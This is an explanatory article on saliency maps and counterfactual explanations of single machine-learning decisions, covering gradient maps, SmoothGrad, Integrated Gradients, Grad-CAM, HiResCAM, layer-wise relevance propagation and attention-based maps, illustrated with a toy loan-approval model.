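# Saliency maps and counterfactual explanations of individual machine-learning decisions

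## What saliency maps and counterfactual explanations each tell you

Saliency maps and counterfactual explanations are two methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model, such as the label a program gives to one photograph or a bank's refusal of one loan application. A saliency map gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. For a photograph, the numbers form a second picture in which the most influential pixels are the brightest. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input, close to the original, for which the model gives a different decision. For a refused loan application, it might be the same application with a higher income, which the bank would have accepted. People want such methods because modern models have too many adjustable weights for anyone to find the reason for a decision by reading them. Even the small neural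 network in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which was trained to predict law students' grades, has 941.

Both methods give *post-hoc* explanations, which people produce after training for a model that was not designed to explain itself. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) contrasted such explanations with transparency, which means understanding a model's mechanism, though he added that the division is not absolute. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) distinguished how a model functions from how it behaved in a particular case.

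The explanations are also *local*, meaning that each holds for one input, and the same model may need a quite different explanation for another. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) gives a good example from a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA. Over 4,512 test compounds, the presence of an epoxide, a molecular fragment with a known toxic effect, generally pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic", but in almost all the steroids that contained one, its influence was slightly negative. Chemists had known since the 1980s that steroids are immune to epoxides, but an average over all compounds would have hidden this exception.

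### From features to a decision

Here, a *classifier* is a function that takes the features of a case and returns a score. Features are the numbers that describe the case, such as an income and a debt, the brightness of each pixel in a scan, or the count of each word in a document. A *threshold* then turns the score into a decision. The score and the decision are worth distinguishing, as Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) insist in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, because they often concern different things. A lender may use a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default, and still grant credit to a fairly risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough.

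A toy lender will serve as the running example. Its model has two features, income and debt, both in thousands of pounds:

score = 0.10 × income − 0.20 × debt − 3

The lender approves every application with a score of 0 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5 scores 3 − 1 − 3 = −1, so the lender refuses. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. In this model it is the straight line where income equals 30 plus twice the debt. At a debt of 5, the boundary is at an income of 40, which is 10 more than the applicant has.

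The *gradient* lists how fast the score changes as each input changes while the others stay fixed. Here it is (0.10, −0.20), so another thousand pounds of income raises the score by 0.10 and another thousand pounds of debt lowers it by 0.20. These two numbers make up a very small saliency map, and each is an *attribution*, the number assigned to one feature. An attribution's sign gives the direction of the feature's influence and its size gives the strength, so a pound of debt counts twice as much as a pound of income. Because the formula is a weighted sum, every applicant has the same gradient, including those the lender approves. A neural network's score is a nonlinear function of its inputs, so its gradient differs from one case to the next and each photograph has its own map.

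A counterfactual explanation of the same refusal takes the form of another application. Several would do:

| Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (actual) | 5 (actual) | −1 | refusal |
| 40 | 5 | 0 | approval |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | approval |
| 32 | 1 | 0 | approval |

Any point on or beyond the boundary reverses the decision. Which point is closest to the applicant depends on how we weigh a pound of income against a pound of debt. If the two count equally and we measure distance in a straight line, the closest point has an income of 32 and a debt of 1, although most people would find it easier to change one feature than both.

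### Influence on a score and change of a decision

The gradient is a pair of rates, in points of score per thousand pounds. The counterfactual is in pounds, like the application itself. From the gradient the applicant can work out that a thousand pounds off the debt does more good than a thousand pounds on the income, but not that five thousand off the debt would be enough. From the counterfactual she gets a target, and no idea of what the model would make of her if she got halfway there. (It would refuse her again: with a debt of 2.5 she scores −0.5.)

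If the lender raises the threshold from 0 to 1, the gradient does not change, because the formula for the score is the same, but the counterfactuals do. The applicant now needs an income of 50, and paying off her whole debt is no longer enough because it raises her score only to 0.

Someone who knows the gradient, the score and the threshold can recover this model's counterfactuals by division: a gap of 1, at 0.10 per thousand pounds, takes ten thousand pounds to close. This works because the score is a weighted sum. Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed a model that is not a weighted sum, in which the feature with the largest attribution has no effect on the decision. It has three features, A, B and C, each either present (1) or absent (0). The score is A + B + 10AC + 10BC, and the decision is positive if the score is at least 1. With all three features present, the score is 22. They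 computed the attributions with SHAP, a popular method that adds the features one at a time, measures how much each raises the score, and averages the results over every possible order. A and B receive 6 each, and C receives 10. Removing C lowers the score from 22 to 2, which is still above the threshold, and C contributes nothing when A and B are absent. The decision is reversed only if A and B are both removed.

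Computing the attributions for the decision instead of the score still doesn't show which changes would reverse the decision. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues tried this, C's attribution fell to 0, as expected, and A and B received 0.5 each. In their example, the decision is positive whenever A *or* B is present, but a rule that requires A *and* B yields the same attributions. Under the "or" rule, both features must be removed to change the decision, while under the "and" rule, removing either is enough. Similarly, a refused borrower who learns only that income and loan amount weighed most heavily cannot tell whether changing one would have been enough, whether both had to change, or whether even changing both would have failed.

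These examples are artificial and show only that the gap can arise, but the same researchers found similar differences when they compared the two kinds of explanation in three case studies with real business data. They do not present the gap as a defect of attribution methods, which were designed to explain scores.

Counterfactual explanations are also incomplete. Unlike a saliency map, which has an entry for every feature, a counterfactual can leave out features that affect the decision. "With no debt you would have got the loan" doesn't mention income, although income counts in every decision this lender makes. Wachter and colleagues applied this point to discrimination. If the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but if it leaves race alone, the decision may still have depended on it, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on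 which a decision depends.

The two kinds of explanation therefore suit different uses. A saliency map is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether an image classifier relies on the animal or on the snow behind it. Wachter and colleagues were thinking of the person affected by a decision, and named three things an explanation might help that person do: understand the decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. Suppose the lender's records wrongly show that our applicant has debt. The counterfactual "debt 0" then shows her that the mistake led to the refusal, which gives her a reason to contest it. If the records are right, it shows her what to aim for.

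### Where saliency maps came from

The term "saliency map" was used in the study of vision before it was applied to explaining classifiers, and it still has a different meaning there. Itti and Koch (2001) trace that meaning to a 1985 model of visual attention by Koch and Ullman, which centred on a map of how conspicuous each location in a scene is. The map combines differences in colour, brightness, orientation and motion, and according to Veale, Hafed and Yoshida (2017), in *How is visual salience computed in the brain?*, it has proved an efficient predictor of eye movements. A yellow dot on a blue background is salient in this sense, regardless of any classifier. A saliency map that explains a classifier depends on the classifier as well as the picture, so it may well highlight a dull patch of background that people would not look at.

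Mørch, Kjems and colleagues made an early use of the term for neural networks in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps* (1995). They trained networks on 64 brain scans, for instance to tell whether a person was resting or performing a finger exercise, and defined the saliency of each point in the scan as the change in the network's training error when that point was removed. The resulting map highlighted the part of the brain that handles movement and touch. It described the network as a whole, not its output for any one scan.

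Baehrens and colleagues explained individual decisions using the gradient of the probability that the model assigns to a class, taken at the input in question. In one experiment they used small images of handwritten twos and eights. For a "two", the gradient had large entries where an "eight" would have extra strokes, and when they altered the image step by step in that direction, some of the twos became eights. The gradient therefore also showed how to edit the image, which is already close to a counterfactual. But it was unreliable for this purpose, since some of the eights never turned into twos, however far the researchers moved along the gradient.

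They also described a case in which the gradient fails completely. Three clusters of points lie in a horizontal row, with the middle cluster in one class and the outer two in the other. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class peaks, so the gradient is zero even though horizontal position alone determines the class. There are counterfactuals some distance to the left and right, but the gradient points to neither.

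Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, credited this earlier work and applied the idea to deep networks for image recognition. They started from a case like the toy lender. If the score for a class were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would be the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to a given image a weighted sum approximates it. The weights of that approximation are the gradient, which the network computes in a single backward pass, as the next section describes. They also interpreted a large gradient as marking the pixels that need to change least to move the score most. This resembles a counterfactual, and the resemblance has misled people since. The gradient describes changes in the score, but it does not show how far the pixels would have to change before the label changed,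 or whether the result would still look like a photograph of anything.

### Where counterfactual explanations came from

The other idea comes from philosophy. David Lewis opened his book *Counterfactuals* (1973) with the sentence "If kangaroos had not tails, they would topple over", which Arregui (2025), in *Counterfactuals*, takes as the prototypical counterfactual. Since there are no tailless kangaroos to observe, Lewis considered the situations in which kangaroos lack tails and which otherwise resemble ours as much as that allows. The sentence is true if the kangaroos topple over in all of those situations. Robert Stalnaker had published a similar analysis in 1968. This approach is commonly summarized by saying that a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in the closest possible worlds where its first half holds.

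The hard part is deciding which possible world is closest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) repeats Quine's example of whether Caesar, had he been in charge during the Korean War, would have used the atom bomb or catapults. Either answer can sound right, depending on whether the conversation is about his ruthlessness or his weapons. Similarly, the nearest world in which the refused applicant gets the loan may be one where she earns more or one where she owes less.

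Wachter and colleagues applied this idea to automated decisions. In their example, a person who earns £30,000 is refused a loan and would have got it with an income of £45,000. Such an explanation gives the values that certain variables had, the values they would have needed, and the score the model would then have returned with all other variables unchanged. Ideally, it changes as little as possible. Holding everything else fixed is cruder than what Lewis had in mind, since a higher income often comes with a different job, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method is closer to Judea Pearl's work on causal models than to Lewis's. They also doubted that an explanation should always report the single closest world, because if the smallest change is to something the person cannot alter, several different counterfactuals are more useful to her.

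Their proposal had a forerunner in computing. In 2014 David Martens and Foster Provost explained a document's classification by finding a set of words whose removal would change it, for example the words without which a filter would no longer class a web page as "adult". Wachter and colleagues thought the method was specific to documents. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, including Provost, replied that this was a misreading and generalised the method to other kinds of data.

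### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model computes, and *plausible* if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse the two, and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, she may be worse off than with none. In the milder case of the toy lender, telling a borrower that income mattered more than debt, pound for pound, would sound sensible but be false for this model.

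An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, and their results would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They also think that perfect faithfulness is impossible, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and that researchers should assess how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs.

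The two kinds of explanation differ in how easily they meet this demand. A saliency map is a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and it is hard to check because "mattered" can mean several things. A counterfactual can be checked by feeding the changed input, such as an income of 40, to the model and seeing whether it approves the applicant. It is harder to judge whether the changed input is *realistic*, that is, whether such a case could occur. A debt of −5 would raise the applicant's score, for example, but nobody can have a negative debt. The check can show that this lender's formula approves an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 5, but not whether a person who earned that much would be more likely to repay.

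## Saliency maps computed by passing signals back through the network

A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its weights, then adds up the products and a constant (its *bias*). In most image networks it then applies a *rectified linear unit*, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. This forward pass ends in one score per class. A *backward pass* starts from one of those scores and uses the chain rule to multiply the rates of change of successive layers, down to the score's rate of change with respect to each pixel. Developers train networks with the same procedure, so every standard software library includes it, and it takes little more computation than running the network once or twice.

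Gradient maps and most methods derived from them pass a signal back through the network. These methods differ in what signal they send back and how they change it along the way. They need the network's weights, which are available to its developer but not to someone who was refused a loan.

### Gradient maps

In symbols, the weighted sum that Simonyan and colleagues used to approximate a class score S near a photograph I₀ is:

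S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

One backward pass gives w, the derivatives of the class's raw score with respect to the input values. The method uses the raw score instead of the probability because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of its rivals fall. A colour photograph has three entries of w per pixel, for red, green and blue, and the map keeps the largest absolute value, so a pixel with derivatives of 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 gets 0.05.

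Taking absolute values removes the sign, which distinguishes evidence for the class from evidence against it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that this nevertheless gave clearer maps for photographs. They suggested that this is because the sign can depend on the background, since a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the usual dataset.

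Simonyan and colleagues tested whether their maps could locate objects by entering the 2013 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to draw boxes around the objects in photographs. Their network had been trained only on image labels, without any boxes. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background, used a segmentation algorithm to extend both regions to pixels of similar colour, and drew a box around the largest connected piece. With five guesses per image, their method failed on 46.4% of the images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with boxes. Their own entry from the previous year, also trained with boxes, had failed on 50.0%. The gradient therefore contains information about where an object is, although the result also depended on the segmentation algorithm.

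A gradient map is usually a scatter of bright dots that only roughly follows the object. To find the cause, Smilkov and colleagues changed one photograph in tiny steps. The last image looked the same as the first, and the network classified every image correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely from step to step. A ReLU network's score is a piecewise linear function of its input, and ordinary training does not make the slopes of neighbouring pieces agree. The swings may explain the dots, but Smilkov and colleagues could not rule out that the dots are accurate and the network does rely on scattered pixels.

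A map's appearance also depends partly on how it is displayed. A few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, and the map may look almost entirely black unless the software caps those values. Smilkov and colleagues capped them at the 99th percentile.

### Other rules at the ReLUs

In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus had proposed the *deconvolutional network*, which sends the activation of one unit back down to the image to show the pattern that caused it. Simonyan and colleagues worked out that this amounts to computing a gradient, except at the ReLUs. A gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass, since a unit whose output is stuck at zero does not respond to small changes. Deconvolution disregards the forward pass here and lets the signal through only if the signal itself is positive. *Guided backpropagation*, which Springenberg,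 Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, imposes both conditions. For four units with invented numbers, the rules give:

| Input in the forward pass | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see what the upper layers of their network had learned. The network had none of the usual *max-pooling* layers, which keep only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. Deconvolution relies on a record of where those numbers were, and without it the pictures were unclear. Guided backpropagation produced sharp pictures with or without the record. The researchers noted that neither method computes a true gradient.

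The sharper maps lose information about negative influences. In the third row of the table, guided backpropagation deletes a unit that was active and lowered the score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that neither of the altered rules can identify a negative influence on the output. A worse problem appears when a photograph contains two objects. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) computed guided backpropagation for a picture of a cat and a dog, once for "tiger cat" and once for "boxer", and obtained nearly identical maps. A map that hardly changes with the class does little to explain why the network chose one class over the other. Nie and colleagues later traced the crisp outlines to a partial reconstruction of the input image, as Draelos and Carin (2020) summarise in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM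 for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. In tests, the method still produced convincing pictures after the network's weights were randomised, which erased everything the network had learned.

### SmoothGrad

If the trouble with the plain gradient is that it fluctuates over tiny distances, an average over the neighbourhood should be steadier. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map M, repeats this n times and averages:

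SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting σ to 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies, each of which needs its own backward pass. The averaging also works with other methods, including guided backpropagation. Training the network on noisy images makes its maps even cleaner.

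Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient, especially for objects against a uniform background. They acknowledged that there was no ground truth to measure against. Their visual comparison is evidence of what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. The separate argument for faithfulness rests on the claim that the local fluctuations are meaningless, which Smilkov and colleagues called a conjecture.

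The added noise also introduces some error because it pushes pixels out of the valid range. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and σ is 15% of that range, nearly half the noisy copies of a pixel at 250 lie above 255. No photograph contains such values, and the network's behaviour on them is arbitrary. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to out-of-range samples, puts its share as high as 12.6%, and proposes sampling that adapts to the limits of the range.

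### Integrated Gradients

Averaging nearby gradients does not help when all of them are zero, as they can be at the top of a steep climb. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input as an example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map assigns x no influence, although the output would drop to 0 if x were 0. The same thing can happen in an image classifier whose score is already close to its maximum: a feature may be responsible for the whole score and still have a derivative near 0.

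Their remedy is to measure the whole climb. They choose a baseline x′, draw a straight line from it to the input x, and accumulate the gradient along the line:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient along the path from baseline to input, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value. In the example with baseline 0 and input x = 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is therefore ½, the change is 2, and the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1.

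That equals f(2) − f(0). For any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property, called *completeness*, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. It also provides a check on the arithmetic, since a computer approximates the integral with a sum over m steps. With five steps in the example, at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the attribution is 0.8 instead of 1, so five steps are too few. With 25 steps, it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

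They derived the method from *axioms*, properties that any attribution should have, because they had found no experiment that could separate a bad explanation from a bad model. Besides completeness, the axioms are these:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient fails this in the example above.
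- **Dummy:** a feature on which the output does not depend gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, whatever their internal wiring.
- **Linearity:** the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- **Symmetry:** two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values get equal attributions.

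Sundararajan and colleagues argued that accumulating gradients along a path is the only way to satisfy completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and linearity together, and that the straight line is the only path that also respects symmetry. These uniqueness claims were too strong. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, cite published counterexamples and prove uniqueness under four other sets of axioms, one of which replaces symmetry with a stronger condition.

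Even with the axioms settled, choosing a method takes some judgement. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the whole credit of 1, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline. SHAP averages over the orders in which the inputs are added, so it gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

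The method did find real faults. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein, atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions. This helped Sundararajan and colleagues discover that a mistake in the architecture had kept the network from fully combining information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. Another network, which sorts questions by the type of answer they need, had learned to associate the name "charles" with yes-or-no questions.

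### What the baseline decides

For a weighted sum, such as the toy lender's score of 0.10 × income − 0.20 × debt − 3, the gradient is the same everywhere and the integral disappears. The attribution is just the weight times the difference from the baseline. Suppose that the average applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 4, and hence a score of 0.2. Our refused applicant, with an income of 30 and a debt of 5, scores −1. Her income receives 0.10 × (30 − 40) = −1.0 and her debt receives −0.20 × (5 − 4) = −0.2, which add up to the difference of −1.2. Compared with the average applicant, she was refused mostly for her income. Other baselines give other reasons:

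| Baseline (income, debt) | Score at the baseline | Attribution to income | Attribution to debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 4 (average applicant) | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| 0, 0 | −3 | +3.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| 40, 5 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 30, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 32, 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

Compared with an applicant who has nothing, her income is a strong point in her favour. The last three baselines are counterfactual applications that the lender would only just have approved. They attribute the refusal entirely to income, entirely to debt, or mostly to debt. Every row satisfies completeness and the other axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero, but these three all score exactly zero and still give different attributions. Without knowing the baseline, a reader can't tell whether an attribution explains why she was refused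 when the average applicant was not, or why she was refused when someone with her income and no debt was not.

The usual baseline for images is black, because a black image shows no object. But wherever the photograph itself is black, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so when a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the ball is missing from the map. Smilkov and colleagues observed that any map that multiplies gradients by pixel values has this problem. An image of random noise would also contain no object, but Sundararajan and colleagues thought that black gave cleaner edges. They warn against constructing a baseline just to get a score of zero, because a photograph of a microscope with an imperceptible alteration can score zero for "elephant", and traces of the alteration would then show up in the map. For text, their baseline replaces each word with a vector of zeros.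 No word corresponds to that vector, but training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so the zero vector is close to theirs.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other possible baselines, including the average of the data, a blurred copy of the image and a random sample of training examples. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and ask researchers to report the baseline with the map.

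### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

All the maps so far pass signals back to the pixels, but the signals can also stop at a layer inside the network. A *convolutional network*, the standard image classifier of the 2010s, slides small pattern detectors over the image. Each detector produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers that are high where its pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer, the patterns are complex, often parts of objects, and the grid still preserves their rough positions. Selvaraju and colleagues regard this layer as the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail.

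*Class activation mapping* (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2015, works for networks that average each feature map Aᵏ over all its cells and then compute a class score as a weighted sum of those averages, with weights wₖ. Because the order of averaging and summing doesn't matter, the score also equals the average of Σₖ wₖAᵏ over all cells. The map shows the value of this sum at each cell, so it shows exactly how the score arises from the last layer. But few networks have this form, and rebuilding a network to fit it lowers accuracy. In a comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, the change raised the error of VGG-16, a well-known network, from 30.4% to 33.4%.

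Grad-CAM needs no rebuilding. It takes the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of every feature map, averages it over the Z cells of each map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏ(cell), and map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. On a network of the CAM type, Grad-CAM and CAM agree. On VGG-16, with five guesses allowed per image, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps missed the object on 46.4% of images, compared with 51.5% for boxes from the plain gradient. Grad-CAM also distinguishes the cat from the dog, unlike guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the two maps to show the cat's region and its stripes in one picture, but the fine detail still comes from guided backpropagation and has the faults described above.

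Here is the calculation for two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, with invented numbers. In this example, the score is a weighted sum of the eight cells, so its gradients are the weights.

| Cell | Map 1 | Gradient, map 1 | Map 2 | Gradient, map 2 | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM | Real contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
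| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The average gradient is (3 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 1 for map 1 and −1 for map 2, so the weighted sum is map 1 minus map 2, and the ReLU removes the −3. Grad-CAM highlights the top left and the bottom right equally. But the real contributions, in the last column, come from multiplying each cell by its own gradient, and they add up to the score of 1. The top left raised the score by 6 and the bottom right *lowered* it by 2, a difference Grad-CAM misses because it averages the gradients first.

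Draelos and Carin identified this flaw and proposed a fix called HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the maps. They proved that for any convolutional network that ends in a single fully connected layer (the case in the table), HiResCAM highlights only places that raised the class score. In their experiments on photographs, Grad-CAM's highlighted areas were often larger and rounder than HiResCAM's. In one example, a viewer would probably have preferred Grad-CAM's map, which marked only the plant in a photograph labelled "potted plant", but it was wrong because the network had also used other parts of the picture.

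Neither version can show fine detail. The last layer of VGG-16 has a grid of 14 × 14 cells for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, so each number in the map covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels. The smooth outlines on the screen come from interpolating between these 196 numbers. The coarse grid hardly matters for an animal that fills the frame, but it does for small objects. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) calculated that an object needs to span roughly two cells in each direction, four in all, for the brightest point of the map to fall reliably inside it. A tumour that covers 2% of a scan occupies about four cells of a 14 × 14 grid but only one cell of a 7 × 7 grid. In their tests on brain scans and everyday photographs, adding a finer layer began to help when the target was smaller than about 3.3 to 4.5 cells, close to the prediction.

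The same work shows a problem with judging maps by whether they find the object. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced the full gradient with a simplified version that keeps only its dominant spatial patterns. Only the full gradient describes exactly how the score changes when the feature maps change slightly, but the simplified version found tumours better. Its maps were 2.19 times as concentrated on the tumour as a uniform map would be, against 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM. A doctor who wants the tumour outlined might well choose the simplified version, but a developer who wants to know what the network computed should prefer the full gradient.

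### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the score as a quantity to be shared out. The whole score starts as the *relevance* of the output unit. Each unit then passes its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of lower unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to upper unit j, and k ranges over all the units that feed j. The *conservation rule* requires the total attribution to stay the same from layer to layer, so that the pixels' attributions add up to the score. Sarpong and Commey treat this rule as the method's defining choice, just as the baseline and the path define Integrated Gradients.

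For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. One hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 4, another computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 2, and the output is the first plus twice the second, which is 8. Each hidden unit contributes 4 to the output, so each gets a relevance of 4. The first unit splits its relevance 3 to 1, passing 3 back to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The second unit received 3 and −1, which sum to 2, so it passes 4 × 3/2 = 6 back to x₁ and 4 × (−1/2) = −2 to x₂. In total, x₁ gets 9 and x₂ gets −1, which still sum to 8.

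Multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same numbers more quickly. The gradient of the output is 3 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so the products are 9 and −1. Sarpong and Commey, and also Wang and colleagues, note that the basic version of LRP is equivalent to gradient times input on ReLU networks without biases. Its maps for these networks therefore contain the gradient's noise. Other versions of LRP use different sharing rules and give different maps.

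The division in the formula produces very large relevances when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives contributions of 100 and −99, its output is 1, and it passes down 100 and −99 times its own relevance. The usual fix is to add a small number ε to the denominator, which limits the size of these shares but loses some of the relevance.

Sundararajan and colleagues raised a more basic objection, which is that LRP depends on how a network is wired as well as on what it computes. They wrote one function in two ways:

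f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The functions f and g give the same output for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 that output is 1, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for both functions. LRP gave different attributions for f and for g (the shortcut through the gradient does not apply, because both contain a constant). How serious this is depends on the purpose of the explanation. An explanation of which features of an application led to a refusal should not vary with the programmer's style, though someone studying the inside of the network may regard its structure as part of the answer.

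### Maps for transformers

Most current language models, and many image models, are *transformers*. A transformer cuts its input into *tokens*, which are pieces of words or square patches of an image. In each *attention* layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. The weights add up to 1, and the network computes them afresh for each input. They take no extra computation to obtain and look very much like a saliency map, so displaying them as one is tempting.

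Attention weights make a poor saliency map for several reasons. An attention weight gives the proportion of a token's information that is mixed in, but not how that information affects the output. A patch with a weight of 0.6 whose content would move the score by 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a patch with a weight of 0.1 whose content would move the score by 3 contributes 0.3, five times as much. Content can also lower the score, which attention weights can't show because they are never negative. After a few layers, each position holds a mixture of many tokens, so a weight on a patch's position is no longer a weight on that patch. Information also travels by routes other than attention, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 about an older type of network, in which a memory cell carried information past the attention mechanism.

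*Attention rollout*, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, accounts for the mixing. It multiplies the attention weights along each route through the layers from input to output, then adds up the products. If the output position gives position B a weight of 0.6 in the second layer, and B gives patch A a weight of 0.5 in the first, that route adds 0.3 to patch A's total. The method still leaves out how the content affects the score. It also doesn't take the class into account, so it produces the same map for "cat" and "dog".

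Relevance propagation can take the content into account, but it needs new rules for attention layers. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, whereas an attention layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so the method has to divide the relevance between them. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) provides such rules.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, compared these maps on Qwen2.5-VL, a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images in words. It produces its answer token by token, and each token has its own map. Gong and colleagues proposed a map of *direct contributions*. For each image patch, they multiplied the attention weight by the effect of the patch's content on the next token's score, then summed the products over all layers. In one test they removed the pixels that each map ranked highest, and in another they showed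 the model only those pixels. The table gives the likelihood of the model's original answer for 1,000 captioned photographs, on a scale where the untouched image is 100 and a blank one is 0.

| Map | Top 30% removed (lower is better) | Only top 30% shown (higher is better) | Extra backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 78.3 | 28.0 | yes |
| Raw attention | 73.5 | 16.0 | no |
| Attention rollout | 58.5 | 38.4 | no |
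| AttnLRP | 52.9 | 45.7 | yes |
| Direct contributions | 50.3 | 45.2 | no |

Rollout is far better than raw attention here, except on the highest-ranked pixels. When only 5% of the pixels were removed, the two methods scored 84.8 and 84.4. The direct contributions roughly match AttnLRP and take almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the values they use. They omit all indirect influence, in which a patch affects one position and that position affects the answer. Gong and colleagues justify this omission with earlier findings that indirect influence is small, and concede that other maps may be more faithful.

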